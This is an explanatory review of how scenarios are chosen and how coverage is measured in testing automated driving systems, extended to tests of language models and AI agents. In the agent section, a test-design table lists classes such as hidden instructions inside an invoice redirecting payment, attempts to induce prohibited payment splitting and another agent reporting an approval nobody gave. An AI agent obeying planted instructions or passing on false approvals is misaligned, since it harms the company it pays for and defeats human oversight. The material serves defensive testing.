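In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023), Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues measure coverage as the share of possible feature combinations that occur in the recorded data. They arrange the features in a tree, so that overtaking, for example, appears only under roads with several lanes. A computer then lists every combination the tree allows and checks which ones occur. Three independent yes-or-no features give eight possible classes, so a recording that contains only one of these classes has 12.5% coverage.

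The test used 1,104 hours of simulated city driving, divided into 113,767 segments. Features of the road and its signs reached 100% coverage after 12,233 segments. Road and traffic features together reached only 48%, and the full tree reached 26%, with 3,702 classes missing. The driving was the same in each case, so a coverage figure means little without the list of features used to calculate it.

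For road and traffic features combined, 15 of the 175 observed classes accounted for three-quarters of the segments. More driving of the same kind would mostly have added more segments from those 15 classes.

Some of the missing combinations were easy to explain. Heavy traffic never occurred at a yield sign because the three maps contained only one junction with a yield sign, on a small side road. Overtaking never occurred together with a lane change, though real drivers routinely combine the two. That gap probably comes from the simulator or from how the researchers defined the two features. They made many choices of this kind. For example, they counted a car as "in a junction" if it was there for at least 80% of the segment.

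### When new data stops adding anything

One way to decide when to stop recording is to look for saturation, the point at which more data hardly changes the results. The 2025 review describes several attempts to do this. Hartjen and colleagues counted distinct sequences of manoeuvres and expected the number to level off. They also measured how far a distribution estimated from part of the data differed from one based on all of it. Glasmacher and colleagues treated each scenario as a small region in the space of possible parameter values, then used the growth of the total covered area to estimate its eventual size.

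None of these methods provides an obvious stopping point. The final number of manoeuvre sequences is unknown, and Glasmacher's measure reaches 100% only with infinite data. The curve may also level off simply because the cars keep using the same roads.

Hauer and colleagues offer a more definite rule, based on the coupon collector's problem. Someone collecting football stickers gets new ones quickly at first, but the last few take a long time. With 20 equally common types, the average number of stickers needed is

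20 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20) ≈ 72.

Hauer and colleagues treat scenario types as stickers to collect and each recorded scenario as one draw. Collecting the last five types takes about 46 of the 72 draws.

Scenario types are not equally common, and the rarest ones largely determine how long the collection takes. If a type has probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n observations is

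1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a type that makes up one observation in 1,000, this is 63% after 1,000 observations and 95% after about 3,000.

To use the rule, a team counts how often each known type occurs and adds an imaginary type with a probability such as one in 1,000. A computer draws types at random until every type, including the imaginary one, has appeared, and repeats this many times. The team then finds the number of draws that was enough in 95% of the runs. If it has recorded more scenarios than that without finding a new type, it can stop.

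Hauer and colleagues tried this on four sets of frequencies. Three were invented, and the one with six types came from American driving data. The table shows the number of observations needed for 95% confidence.

| Known types | New type is 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| 45 | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| 6 | 3,063 | 29,988 | 299,330 |
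| 30 | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |

The set with 30 types needs far more data in the first column because 15 of its known types are already rarer than one in 1,000. (The formula gives about 299,600 for the last column, and the frequencies don't explain why the first two results are 11% higher.)

Hauer and colleagues concluded that the number of types made little difference. Roßberg and colleagues used the same rule for their highD figures, but going from 64 categories to 253 raised the number of scenarios required for a type that occurs once in 1,000 about ninefold. The two results are compatible because finer categories are usually rarer. Roßberg and colleagues had 9,841 scenarios in their training data. A category containing just one of them would by itself require about 29,500 scenarios, which is close to their result of 29,986 for 128 categories. They therefore had more than the 3,853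 scenarios required for 64 categories, but far fewer than 128 categories required.

A team can't use these numbers to estimate how much real driving it needs, because Roßberg and colleagues had balanced their data to include similar numbers of cars keeping their lane, moving left and moving right. The frequencies therefore didn't match those of normal traffic.

### Estimating the unseen share

The coupon rule looks for one missing type at a time, but thousands of very rare types can add up to a substantial share of traffic. Good-Turing estimation addresses this by using the types that have appeared exactly once. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) gives the formula:

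chance that the next observation is a new type ≈ f₁ / n,

where f₁ is the number of types seen once and n is the number of observations. The reasoning is simple. If someone removed one observation at random and then put it back, it would look new only if it was the sole example of its type. That is true of f₁ of the n observations.

Suppose 1% of traffic consists of 1,000 rare types, each with a probability of one in 100,000. After 30,000 observations, a team can expect to have seen about 259 of them, 222 exactly once. Dividing 222 by 30,000 gives an estimate of 0.74% for the share of traffic made up of types the team hasn't seen. This matches the true share of the 741 missing types, or about one observation in 135. A team might have stopped at 30,000 observations if it had considered only the chance of seeing a particular type with a probability of one in 10,000, which is 95% by then.

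The estimate is less reliable with little data. A small sample may contain no type seen only once, which makes the estimate zero. The *k-means++* article warns that a stopping rule based on this estimate alone can stop too early.

The method can also give a rough idea of how much experts have left to say. In Zhu's workshops, 107 of the 122 difficult conditions came up in only one scenario. The other 15 came up at least twice each, so there were at least 137 mentions, and the chance that the next one would be new was at most 107/137, or 78%. Experts' suggestions aren't random draws, but this supports the impression that the experts had many more conditions to suggest.

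The answer again depends on how finely people divide the types. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) studied this with data from wearable motion sensors. They divided the same 1,533 recordings into 14 activities, then 44 states that included the sensor's tilt, then 78 that also included how vigorous the movement was. The share of data in states with few examples rose each time. With an even finer division, about 95% of the data was in states with fewer than five examples. They calculated that figure from observed frequencies, which give an unseen state a share of zero, so it measures how thin the data is but doesn't directly measure unseen states.

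### What the stopping rules assume

Both methods depend on someone noticing that a scenario is new. If experts define a cut-in as any slower car moving into the lane, they will count a car that moves in and then brakes for stopped traffic as another cut-in. Automatic sorting may not help, because the network that Roßberg and colleagues trained puts every scenario into the nearest existing category, and would do so even with a manoeuvre unlike anything in its training data. A team can therefore satisfy the stopping rule by using broad categories, without learning anything more about traffic.

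The calculations also assume that observations are independent. A hundred cut-ins from one traffic jam provide much less information than a hundred from different roads and days. In highD, de Gelder and colleagues treated each vehicle in turn as the automated car, so the same event can appear several times from different viewpoints.

Traffic must also stay the same, but automated cars may change it. If they leave longer gaps than human drivers do, other cars may cut in more often than in the recordings. *Bellman Language Models* (2026), which applies similar reasoning to conversations with AI agents, handles such changes by restarting its count of observations. It uses the "rule of three": if the last n observations included nothing new, then with 95% confidence, less than 3/n of future observations will be of a new type. That confidence level is only approximate if a team checks after every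 observation and stops as soon as the result looks good.

The hardest choice is how rare a scenario type must be before the team stops looking for it. De Gelder and colleagues extracted about 237,000 scenarios from highD, or roughly six per kilometre. At that rate, a type with a probability of one in 100,000 occurs about every 17,000 kilometres. One in 100,000 is the strictest threshold in either study, yet many drivers would meet such a scenario every year or two.

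Serious dangers can be far rarer. If a wheel rolls across the motorway once every 10 million kilometres, a team needs about 30 million kilometres of recordings for a 95% chance of capturing it at least once. The team might then have only one example, at one speed and one angle. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if many triggering conditions are this rare, finding enough of them before release may be unaffordable, even if the car is safe enough.

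## Enumerating, searching for and generating scenarios

A team that wants to test how a car responds to a loose wheel on the motorway can have a computer build the scenario and vary it thousands of times, instead of first recording 30 million kilometres of traffic. The computer can combine conditions from a list, search parameter ranges for values that make the car fail, or use a language model or other generative model to turn a description into a scenario. People still have to supply the list, the ranges or the description.

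### Covering combinations

Enumeration needs a list of what a scenario can contain. Engineers often write it as an ontology, a machine-readable description of concepts and how they relate. An ontology might state that a lorry is a vehicle, that every vehicle occupies a lane, and that motorways have no pedestrian crossings. Software can then build the scenes these rules allow. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues say in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) that people can easily understand the resulting scenarios, but that experts' ontologies may lag behind new traffic rules and driving habits.

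Even a short list of conditions produces too many combinations to test on a track. If a team describes cut-ins by light, road surface, gap, speed difference and type of vehicle, with four values each, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Combinatorial testing reduces the number by covering every pair or triple of values instead of every full combination. It assumes that most failures need only two or three conditions to coincide.

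For these five factors, 16 tests can cover every pair. Each cell in the table is one test, and its three numbers stand for the gap, the speed difference and the type of vehicle.

| | Day | Dusk | Lit night | Unlit night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 1-1-1 | 2-2-2 | 3-3-3 | 4-4-4 |
| Wet | 2-3-4 | 1-4-3 | 4-1-2 | 3-2-1 |
| Snowy | 3-4-2 | 4-3-1 | 1-2-4 | 2-1-3 |
| Icy | 4-2-3 | 3-1-4 | 2-4-1 | 1-3-2 |

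Five factors with four values each form ten pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, for a total of 160. Each test includes ten of these combinations, so at least 16 tests are needed, and this table covers all 160 exactly once. For triples there are 10 × 64 = 640 combinations, and 64 well-chosen tests cover them all.

The 16 tests contain only a quarter of the triples. They include a wet road at dusk with gap 1 but not with gap 2, so a car that fails only in the second situation would pass all 16.

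### The cost of a forgotten factor

Suppose the experts forget a sixth factor, whether the car's sensors are clean or covered with spray, mud or snow. Every test then runs with clean sensors. The team can still report 100% coverage of pairs among the original five factors, but six factors have 240 pairs of values, and the 16 tests cover only 180 of them, or 75%. The 64 tests cover 800 of 1,280 triples, or 62.5%. Running all 1,024 combinations of the original five factors wouldn't help, because none of them includes a dirty sensor.

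If the team had included the sixth factor, it would have needed only a few more than 16 tests to cover every pair, and 64 tests could still have covered every triple.

Within a given list of conditions, enumeration can find failures that people might not look for. *ComOpT* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) applied it to Apollo 6, a version of the driving software that Zhu tested. People supplied the conditions and said which combinations were impossible. The program then built scenarios that added as many new combinations as possible, matched each scenario to a suitable place on a map and drew the remaining values from set ranges. In these tests, Apollo was sometimes unable to make a simple right turn. An expert looking for difficult or memorable situations could easily have left out such a turn.

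Birkemeyer and Schaefer, in *Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, measured how well such test suites find faults. They described motorway scenarios for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead, using 197 features that could form 152 trillion scenarios. They made 62 copies of the software, each with one deliberate error, and counted how many of the errors each suite exposed.

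Suites of 80 scenarios that covered every pair of features found more errors than suites of seven that covered each feature at least once. Random suites of the same sizes had similar median scores, but their results varied more, so a team that runs only one random suite has a greater risk of missing errors.

The study also tested an expert decision about continuous values such as speed and rainfall. The researchers had used expert knowledge to divide each range into three classes, assuming that the software would behave the same way throughout a class. When they instead drew values at random from the whole range, small test suites found more errors than they had with the classes, and large ones found about as many. Birkemeyer and Schaefer also report an earlier experiment in which random values did better than the experts' classes. These results are a good reason not to rely on a few hand-picked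 values. However, people still chose the 197 features, and errors that researchers insert may differ from those that developers make.

### Choosing 100 scenarios out of thousands

A team can also reduce a large set by picking scenarios that are as different as possible. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) did this for a benchmark of driving systems. Its generator combines five vehicle manoeuvres, six positions relative to the automated car and two pedestrian actions. With up to three other road users, it can produce more than a million combinations.

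They wrote each scenario as a row of entries. One row might describe the automated car turning right, a car ahead going straight and a car in the faster lane turning left. The Hamming distance between two scenarios is the number of entries that differ, after listing the other cars in whichever order gives the smallest number. The k-center greedy algorithm then works as follows:

1. Select one scenario to start with.
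2. For each scenario not yet selected, find the distance to the nearest selected one.
3. Select the scenario for which this distance is largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 100.

There were 1,616 possible scenarios with two other cars, and 3,232 when the researchers added a pedestrian. They picked 100 from each set. Every scenario in each set differed from its nearest pick in at most two entries, and the picks included every manoeuvre and every position.

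Two entries can still matter a great deal, because they could change a right turn with a car ahead into driving straight on with a car behind. The distance counts every change equally, so someone who knows which changes affect the car's task would have to add weights. The coverage figures also don't show that these 100 scenarios reveal more failures than another 100 would.

Chang and colleagues realised that ordinary manoeuvres leave out extreme events, such as the car ahead braking as hard as it can, so they added 27 near-accidents based on Californian collision reports. They ran 30 variations of every scenario with two simple driving programs and checked the programs' driving against rules on safety, traffic law and comfort.

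In scenarios with pedestrians or cyclists, a learned program broke at least one rule in 97.7% of ordinary runs and 92.7% of near-accidents. For a conventional program, the figures were 86.4% and 98.0%. Many of these violations may have been minor, but a team that tested only near-accidents would have missed a lot of the learned program's mistakes.

### Searching for the dangerous values

Enumeration picks scenarios without regard to how the car performs, whereas a search algorithm uses the result of each test to choose the next scenario. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) found that search was the most widely used technique for testing whole driving systems. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 86 papers and classed random sampling and combinatorial testing as "naive" search, as opposed to search guided by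 optimisation or machine learning.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) defines a search problem by the system under test, the space of possible inputs, a fitness function that scores each test, and a rule for deciding whether the test failed. For the cut-in, the input space is the logical scenario, with its ranges for the gap and the speed difference. The fitness function could be one divided by the shortest time to collision during the run, so a higher score means more danger.

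An evolutionary algorithm starts with some random cut-ins, runs them in a simulator, scores each by how the automated car responds and keeps those with the highest scores. It then mixes their parameters, makes small random changes and runs the new versions, repeating the process over many generations. Suppose it keeps one cut-in with a gap of 15 metres and a speed difference of 20 km/h, and another with 40 metres and 38 km/h. Their times to collision as the other car moves in are 2.7 and 3.8 seconds. Combining the shorter gap with the larger speed difference gives 1.4 seconds.

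*Two is Better Than One* (2023) explains that a search algorithm has to divide its effort between refining the dangerous scenarios it knows and trying unfamiliar ones. If it only refines known scenarios, it can get stuck near them and miss other dangerous ones. For example, an algorithm built on the assumption that a longer starting distance is always safer would have missed the crash in Zhu's simulations.

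People choose which scenarios a search algorithm can try and the fitness function that scores them. If the logical scenario keeps the other car at a constant speed, no search will find the case where that car brakes for stopped traffic. If the fitness function covers only the car ahead, it won't steer the search towards a sudden stop in front of a lorry. Zhou and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns by trial and error to cause failures, is extremely sensitive to how people define its reward. A badly chosen reward can lead the algorithm to artificial failures instead of realistic weaknesses.

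### Search against chance and against experts

Guided search often does better than random testing. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a study that compared the two and found that suitable fitness functions led the search to varied, dangerous situations at junctions.

*TESTNAV* (2026) gives a more precise comparison for a search through combinations of disturbances to a system's input. The method looks for disturbances that harm performance a lot while changing the input as little as possible. These aims conflict, so it keeps every option that no other option beats on both, a set called the Pareto front. It scored 0.704 on a measure that rises the sooner a method finds this front, compared with 0.510 for random search and 0.557 for a search that moved only to better neighbours. The advantage appeared where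 the front was broad, with many different good compromises to find.

Random testing is a low standard, since no engineer would choose a test plan at random. A fair comparison would give the algorithm and the experts the same number of simulator runs and count the distinct faults each found. Counting collisions alone would favour the algorithm, which can produce hundreds of nearly identical crashes from one fault. The experiment by Birkemeyer and Schaefer comes closer because it counted distinct errors, but it compared ways of choosing values, not whole test plans.

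### Are the scenarios realistic?

Some of the Swedish practitioners complained that search algorithms produce unrealistic or extremely unlikely scenarios. Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi tried to measure this in *Synthetic vs. Real* by comparing 1,049 simulated collisions with 282 real ones. The simulated collisions came from DeepScenario, a public dataset whose creators had used random, greedy and learned searches to make Apollo crash on a map of San Francisco. Companies had reported the real collisions, which involved cars in automated mode, to the Californian authorities.

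| Share of collisions | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| In rain | 5.0% | 49.2% |
| In the dark with street lights | 32.6% | 49.6% |
| Rear-end | 63.5% | 41.4% |
| With a pedestrian | 0.4% | 10.1% |
| With unusual road conditions, such as roadworks | 3.2% | 0% |

The difference in rain reflects the choices of the people who set up the search more than it reflects the algorithm. They used only sunny and rainy weather, about equally often. Because the collisions were also split almost equally between the two, rain seems to have made little difference to Apollo in that simulator. Either Apollo handles rain well or the simulator doesn't reproduce rain's effects properly. DeepScenario's lead author told the researchers that the simulator had noticeable gaps. Its weather changed instantly, it had no snow or roadworks, and a collision could throw a car into the air.

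The real collisions are also an imperfect standard, because they depend on where and when companies test their cars, and the reports don't include that information. San Francisco had rain on about 19% of days in 2023, so the low share of collisions in rain might mean that companies did less testing in wet weather.

A test suite also doesn't need to match the frequencies of real crashes. The simulated set included 61 collisions with pedestrians in the rain, while the real one included none. Most people would want a car to be tested in that situation in a simulator before the situation occurs on the road. The mismatch matters if a company uses the failure rate in its tests to predict the crash rate in traffic, but not if it only wants to find faults.

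Song and colleagues also compared individual simulated collisions with real ones and found them similar, but they compared only weather, light, road surface, road condition and type of collision. Two rear-end crashes on a dry, sunny day would look identical on these attributes even if one involved a car that braked impossibly hard, so the result is weak evidence that the movements were realistic.

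Researchers can build realism into the search. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes DoFuzz, which respects basic vehicle dynamics, uses movements learned from real driving, and gives priority to tests in which something new happens. These realism constraints rule out many absurd scenarios, but the stricter they are, the more likely the search is to miss unusual events that are absent from the recordings, such as a wheel bouncing across the motorway.

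It is safest to remove only scenarios with physically impossible movements, and have experts judge whether the others could occur and whether any driver could have avoided the crash. Even an unavoidable collision may show whether the car reduced the harm.

### Scenarios from generative models

Generative models learn patterns from examples and use those patterns to produce new examples. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 31 studies and ten earlier surveys of scenario generation and found that each type of model had different weaknesses.

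A language model can turn a sentence or an accident report into a simulation, but the simulation may run correctly and still make no sense as a traffic situation. Small changes in wording can also produce very different scenarios. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces examples and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. These networks are good at changing the weather or light in a picture, but they can keep producing the same few types of scenario. Diffusion models learn to turn random noise into an image or a set of movements. Their scenes can look convincing even when the vehicles move in impossible ways.

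The review found no standard way to judge the results. It scores the systems on academic influence, reproducibility and coverage of the operational design domain (ODD). Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that these scores don't measure how well the scenarios reveal unsafe driving.

*PlannerForge* (Gao, Müller and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. A user of the system might ask for a junction in Munich with light traffic and a turning lorry. A language model converts the request into a place, road types, an amount of traffic and a mix of vehicles. Ordinary software then fetches the real road layout from an online map and simulates the traffic. The table compares the system's results for 200 requests with those of Scenario Factory 2.0, a rule-based generator.

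| | PlannerForge | Scenario Factory 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios that ran successfully | 193 | 144 |
| Types of road user | 7 | 4 |
| Collision rate of the tested planner | 20.0% | 6.1% |

The first two rows are good evidence that a language model can make a generator more reliable and flexible, though each scenario took about ten times as long to generate. The collision rates are harder to interpret. Scenario Factory received only the name of the city, while PlannerForge received the full request, so the two produced different traffic. The other vehicles also don't react to the tested car. If it slows down, a vehicle behind may drive into it where a real driver would have braked.

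The planner was also poorly tuned initially. When a language model changed the planner's settings, the collision rate across a set of 400 scenarios fell from 19.0% to 8.4%. Many of the original crashes were therefore fairly easy to prevent, and a better planner would have been a harder test of the generator.

Gao and colleagues found a larger difference when they asked language models to edit existing scenarios. In an earlier tool, the model wrote the vehicles' coordinates, and only 31% of the edits were physically valid. In PlannerForge, the model changes routes, driving styles, vehicles or the tested car's goal, and a traffic simulator generates most of the movements. For each type of change, at least 94% of the edits were valid. From the same 200 starting scenarios, the earlier tool produced 16 valid new collisions, and PlannerForge produced 31 to 58, depending on the type of edit.

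These checks don't establish that a scenario is worth testing, and someone still had to ask for the turning lorry. A language model could also write the requests, but someone would then have to notice what it had left out, as in hazard analysis. Chang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by giving a language model summaries of real collision reports for their 27 near-accidents. It wrote each simulation in about 30 seconds, usually with only small corrections needed from people. The reports gave it unusual events, but only ones that had already happened.

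### What generators leave out

*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) reviewed about 150 articles published before 2023 to see which parts of a scenario automatic methods covered. It divided scenarios into five levels: the road itself, its signs and markings, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving road users, and the weather. Methods based on optimisation or recorded data concentrated on moving road users. Temporary changes received the least attention on average, and roadworks later featured in several of Waymo's recalls.

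They also found that none of the automatic methods that addressed all five levels covered everything that was probably relevant on real roads. Missing elements included gravel, snow, yellow lane markings, motorbikes and a broken bulb in a traffic light.

Almost any generator would fail this check, since one missing element is enough. A missing element doesn't always matter, because a car that never drives in snow doesn't need snow in its tests, but motorbikes are common on most roads. The reviewers used their own expert knowledge to find the gaps, so the check can't reveal any that they also missed.

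Anyone can now ask a language model for a motorbike on gravel, but the simulator still has to be able to reproduce both. DeepScenario couldn't include snow or roadworks because its simulator didn't support them. Models that generate video directly may get around this problem. GAIA-1, from the British company Wayve, can produce driving scenes in various kinds of weather from a text description, but Zhou and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily reproduce it because Wayve has kept the data and some of the design secret. Other omissions persist even though fixing them needs no new technology. For example, the ordinary scenarios in *ScenicRules*, from 2026, contain only cars and pedestrians.

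Birkemeyer and colleagues recommended combining methods, so that enumeration provides breadth, optimisation finds dangerous values and data keeps the scenarios realistic. *ScenicRules* does much of this by selecting from enumerated combinations, adding events from collision reports and using each simulation's result to choose the next parameter values.

They also called for a way to judge a set of scenarios regardless of how a team produced it. *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (Putze, de Graaff and colleagues, October 2026) proposed measures of how much the scenarios in a set differ, based on the paths and speeds of the road users. These could show that a generator keeps producing almost the same cut-in. But the measures compare scenarios in which the road, the weather and the road users are fixed, so a set of cut-ins could score well for diversity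 even if none of them took place on a wet road.

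## Choosing scenarios for language models and AI agents

People who test a general-purpose language model have no road network or operational design domain (ODD) to start from, as engineers who generate driving scenarios can. The same model might summarise a contract for one person, explain a blood test to another and write code for a third, and users keep creating new situations. An AI agent, a model that can act through software tools, is harder still to test because what it can do changes whenever someone gives it a new tool or password.

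Teams can narrow the problem by testing one deployment at a time instead of the model in general. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose this for banks and similar firms in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. In their working draft, a deployment includes the model, its tools, its access rights and the environment it runs in. An agent that can only read accounts therefore needs different tests from the same agent with permission to move money. They borrow the ODD from driving but treat it as a list that they expect to grow, with 52 candidate use cases in nine lines of business so far.

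### Turning six use cases into 107 scenarios

Someone still has to say what people use the system for. In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) put this question to 17 specialists from American financial services, then used a language model to expand their answers into test scenarios.

The researchers first designed a worksheet with six entries: the use case, the sector, the users, the intended outcomes, the expected good and bad effects, and the measures of success. Users include people affected indirectly, such as a loan applicant whose loan officer uses the system. They tried the worksheet with experts in healthcare, content moderation and intelligence analysis before using it in finance.

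The researchers recruited the specialists by email from a group interested in AI and sent them the worksheet in advance. Two researchers then met online with two to four specialists from one organisation at a time, usually for an hour. They asked for the organisation's "top" uses of AI that weren't confidential, without defining "top". The specialists mostly chose uses that could make their organisation more productive or efficient.

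The meetings produced six use cases: defending against cyberattacks, helping software developers, bringing together evidence of financial crime, filing reports of suspicious activity, drafting credit memos (which assess a borrower) and supporting call-centre staff. The researchers expanded these with the language model Claude Sonnet 4 in three steps:

1. The model wrote scenario titles and one-sentence descriptions, using the use case, the sector and the effects the specialists had named.
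2. For each approved title, it added the users, outcomes, benefits, risks and measures of success. The researchers supplied a US government list of AI risks as a reference.
3. It wrote a short story about someone using the system and an objective for red-teamers, who are testers who try to make a system misbehave.

Two researchers checked all the output and adjusted the prompts after each step. They ended up with 107 scenarios, or about 18 per use case.

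The expansion added useful detail. Under financial crime, for example, the list includes monitoring cryptocurrency, finding out who really owns a company and detecting manipulated trade invoices. A specialist with an hour to cover everything might not have mentioned any of these. But the list is less varied than the total suggests. "Threat intelligence correlation" and "threat intelligence analysis" are counted as separate scenarios, and detecting threats from employees appears under both cyber defence and financial crime.

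The expansion also couldn't add a seventh use case, because every scenario had to belong to one of the six. If a bank uses AI in ten ways and its specialists name six of them, the tests cover 60% of the uses, whether each use has one scenario or eighteen.

Comparing the six uses with the list by Hsu and colleagues gives a rough idea of what may be missing. The six fall under three of the list's nine lines of business: lending, financial crime and internal functions. None is mainly about retail banking, payments, markets, wealth management, treasury or insurance. The researchers had asked only for the top uses, though, so the specialists may have known of others.

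All six use cases were also internal, even though specialists stressed that the industry "can't get it wrong" with customers. Choong and colleagues suggest that the specialists may have hesitated to discuss systems that customers use directly, or that the industry is cautious about building them. If the specialists did hesitate, the list is least complete for the systems whose mistakes would worry them most.

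The researchers' checks could remove a bad scenario, but people find it much harder to notice a missing one, as the fault tree experiments showed. Choong and colleagues also wrote questions for judging finished scenarios, including one about which scenarios might be missing, but they haven't formally tested these questions with specialists. They acknowledge that the views of large institutions may have shaped the list, and several specialists said smaller institutions depend more on outside suppliers. An hour spent interviewing someone who handles complaints at a small bank would probably improve the list more than generating another hundred scenarios.

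### Blocking inconsistent scenarios

Generated scenarios can also contradict themselves. Hollek, Zargham and Kumar (2026), in *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*, propose a method for blocking such scenarios before they become tests. Like some driving methods, it uses an ontology. Domain experts choose or write the ontology and approve it, and a computer checks every scenario against its rules.

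One example is a hypothetical test of a public health chatbot, set during a 2019 measles outbreak in the United States. The computer would reject a scenario about someone who is immune to measles but has never had the vaccine or the disease, so doctors wouldn't have to review it.

A rule like this can reject real situations too. For example, young babies can be immune for a few months from their mothers' antibodies. People can also be wrong about themselves. A man who tells the chatbot that he is immune, then mentions that he has never had measles or the vaccine, needs a careful answer. The rules should therefore apply to the facts of a scenario but not to what the user believes.

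The experts also decide how the chatbot should behave. They start with a broad requirement, such as not increasing the risk of transmission, and divide it into criteria that a reviewer can check in a single response. One criterion is that the chatbot must ask whether the user has had the vaccine if it doesn't already know.

Each criterion has a weight that reflects how serious a failure would be. The method then calculates

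coverage = Σ weights of tested criteria / Σ weights of all criteria.

Suppose asking about vaccination has a weight of 3 and two other criteria have a weight of 1 each. Testing only the first gives a coverage of 3/5, or 60%, and testing only the other two gives 40%.

Hollek and colleagues report coverage separately from the results, which makes it harder to use a high pass rate to hide how little was tested. In their example, coverage is 62% and the chatbot passes 71% of the criteria tested. If all the criteria had equal weight, those passes would make up only 44% of the full list.

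A criterion counts as covered even if only one question tested it and the reviewer couldn't decide whether the chatbot had passed. Like other coverage figures, this one leaves out anything the experts forgot, such as parents whose babies are too young for the vaccine. Hollek and colleagues describe their early results as encouraging but don't publish a comparison with tests that experts wrote without the method.

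### Scenario classes for agents

Tests of an agent should cover what it does as well as what it says. Hsu and colleagues define the limits of a deployment by how independently the agent works, its ODD, the actions it may and may not take, and the safeguards around it. They then list types of scenario that a balanced set of tests should include. The table applies most of these to an invented agent that pays a company's invoices.

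| Class | Scenario to test |
|---|---|
| Routine task | An approved invoice is well below the agent's payment limit |
| Edge of its authority | An invoice is one dollar above the limit |
| Attempt to induce a prohibited action | A manager asks it to split a large payment into two smaller ones |
| Tool failure | The bank's system stops responding before it confirms a payment |
| Conflicting instructions | Two managers give different payment dates |
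| Hidden instructions | Text inside an invoice tells the agent to use another account |
| Outdated data | A supplier changed banks yesterday, but the agent has the old details |
| Delayed human help | The person who must approve a payment doesn't reply before the deadline |
| Failure between agents | Another agent reports an approval that nobody gave |

The classes work much like HAZOP guide words. "Tool failure" prompts a tester to think about the bank's system, but the tester still has to realise that the agent might pay twice if it tries again.

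Hsu and colleagues also want a record of which conditions, actions, consequences and safeguards the tests covered and which they missed. This is more useful than a single percentage to a team deciding what to test next, because the team can see, for example, that nobody tested what happens when the approver is slow to reply.

Some of the tests check the people who work with the AI system. If a human has to approve every important action, the company needs to know whether that person reads the proposals or just clicks "yes". Hsu and colleagues suggest occasionally inserting a proposal with a serious mistake, blocking it from taking effect and checking whether the reviewer notices. A similar test might have helped Waymo prepare for the incident in which a remote assistant gave a car the wrong answer about a school bus.

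They also recommend repeating tests, because an agent can respond differently to the same task. An agent that fails one run in 20 has a 60% chance of passing ten runs in a row (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). A single pass is therefore weak evidence that an agent handles a scenario reliably, even if everyone agrees that the scenario belongs on the list.

The draft contains no experiment on whether these classes help testers, but an earlier study suggests that such lists can. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a grid for testing language software. Its rows are abilities, such as handling negation or names, and its columns are types of test. One type changes a part of the input that shouldn't affect the answer and checks that the answer stays the same.

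In one experiment, 18 people with experience of language software had two hours to test a model that judged whether two questions meant the same thing. A third had no help, a third received a list of abilities to test, and a third received both the list and tools for producing many examples from a template. People without help found just over two serious faults each on average, those with the list found between five and six, and those with both the list and the tools found just over six.

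Most of the improvement therefore came from telling people what to consider. The groups had only six people each, but the difference was large. Weaver's suggestions, by contrast, didn't help students find more failures in their much shorter sessions.

### Who writes professional test sets

Developers also use large sets of tasks that professionals have written or reviewed. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the AI company OpenAI that has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The researchers used economic statistics to choose the occupations. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output, then looked in each for the five mostly computer-based occupations with the highest total pay. They used a language model to classify the parts of each job as digital or not.

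The professionals who wrote the tasks had at least four years' experience in their occupation, and 14 on average. They had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants. They based the tasks on their own work and matched them to O\*NET, a US government database of what people do in each job. At least three people reviewed every task, and experts rated how well the tasks represented the occupation at 4.43 out of 5 on average.

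This is a careful way to establish that each task is realistic. But reviewers who look at one task at a time can't see what is missing from the set, and most of them came from the same pool as the writers. The comparison with O\*NET is a better check. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, it gives these results:

| What the tasks were compared with | Number in O\*NET | Number covered | Coverage |
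|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 35 | 25 | 71% |
| Work activities | 41 | 26 | 63% |
| Specific job tasks | 1,470 | 208 | 14% |

Coverage falls as the list becomes more detailed, as it did for driving scenarios. 14% coverage isn't necessarily bad for 220 tasks, but there could be many failures in the work that nobody tested.

Some of GDPval's gaps follow from its selection rules, which exclude manual work and tasks that depend on private personal data, specialist company software or conversations with other people. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes *GDPWorks*, a smaller collection that adds 83 tasks covering 36 occupations that GDPval lacks, such as environmental scientists and purchasing managers. These tasks take an expert an estimated median of 4 hours, compared with 2.34 hours for GDPval tasks on the same kind of estimate, and typically come with six source files instead of one. GDPval's choice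 of occupations therefore left out some longer and more complicated computer work as well as physical jobs.

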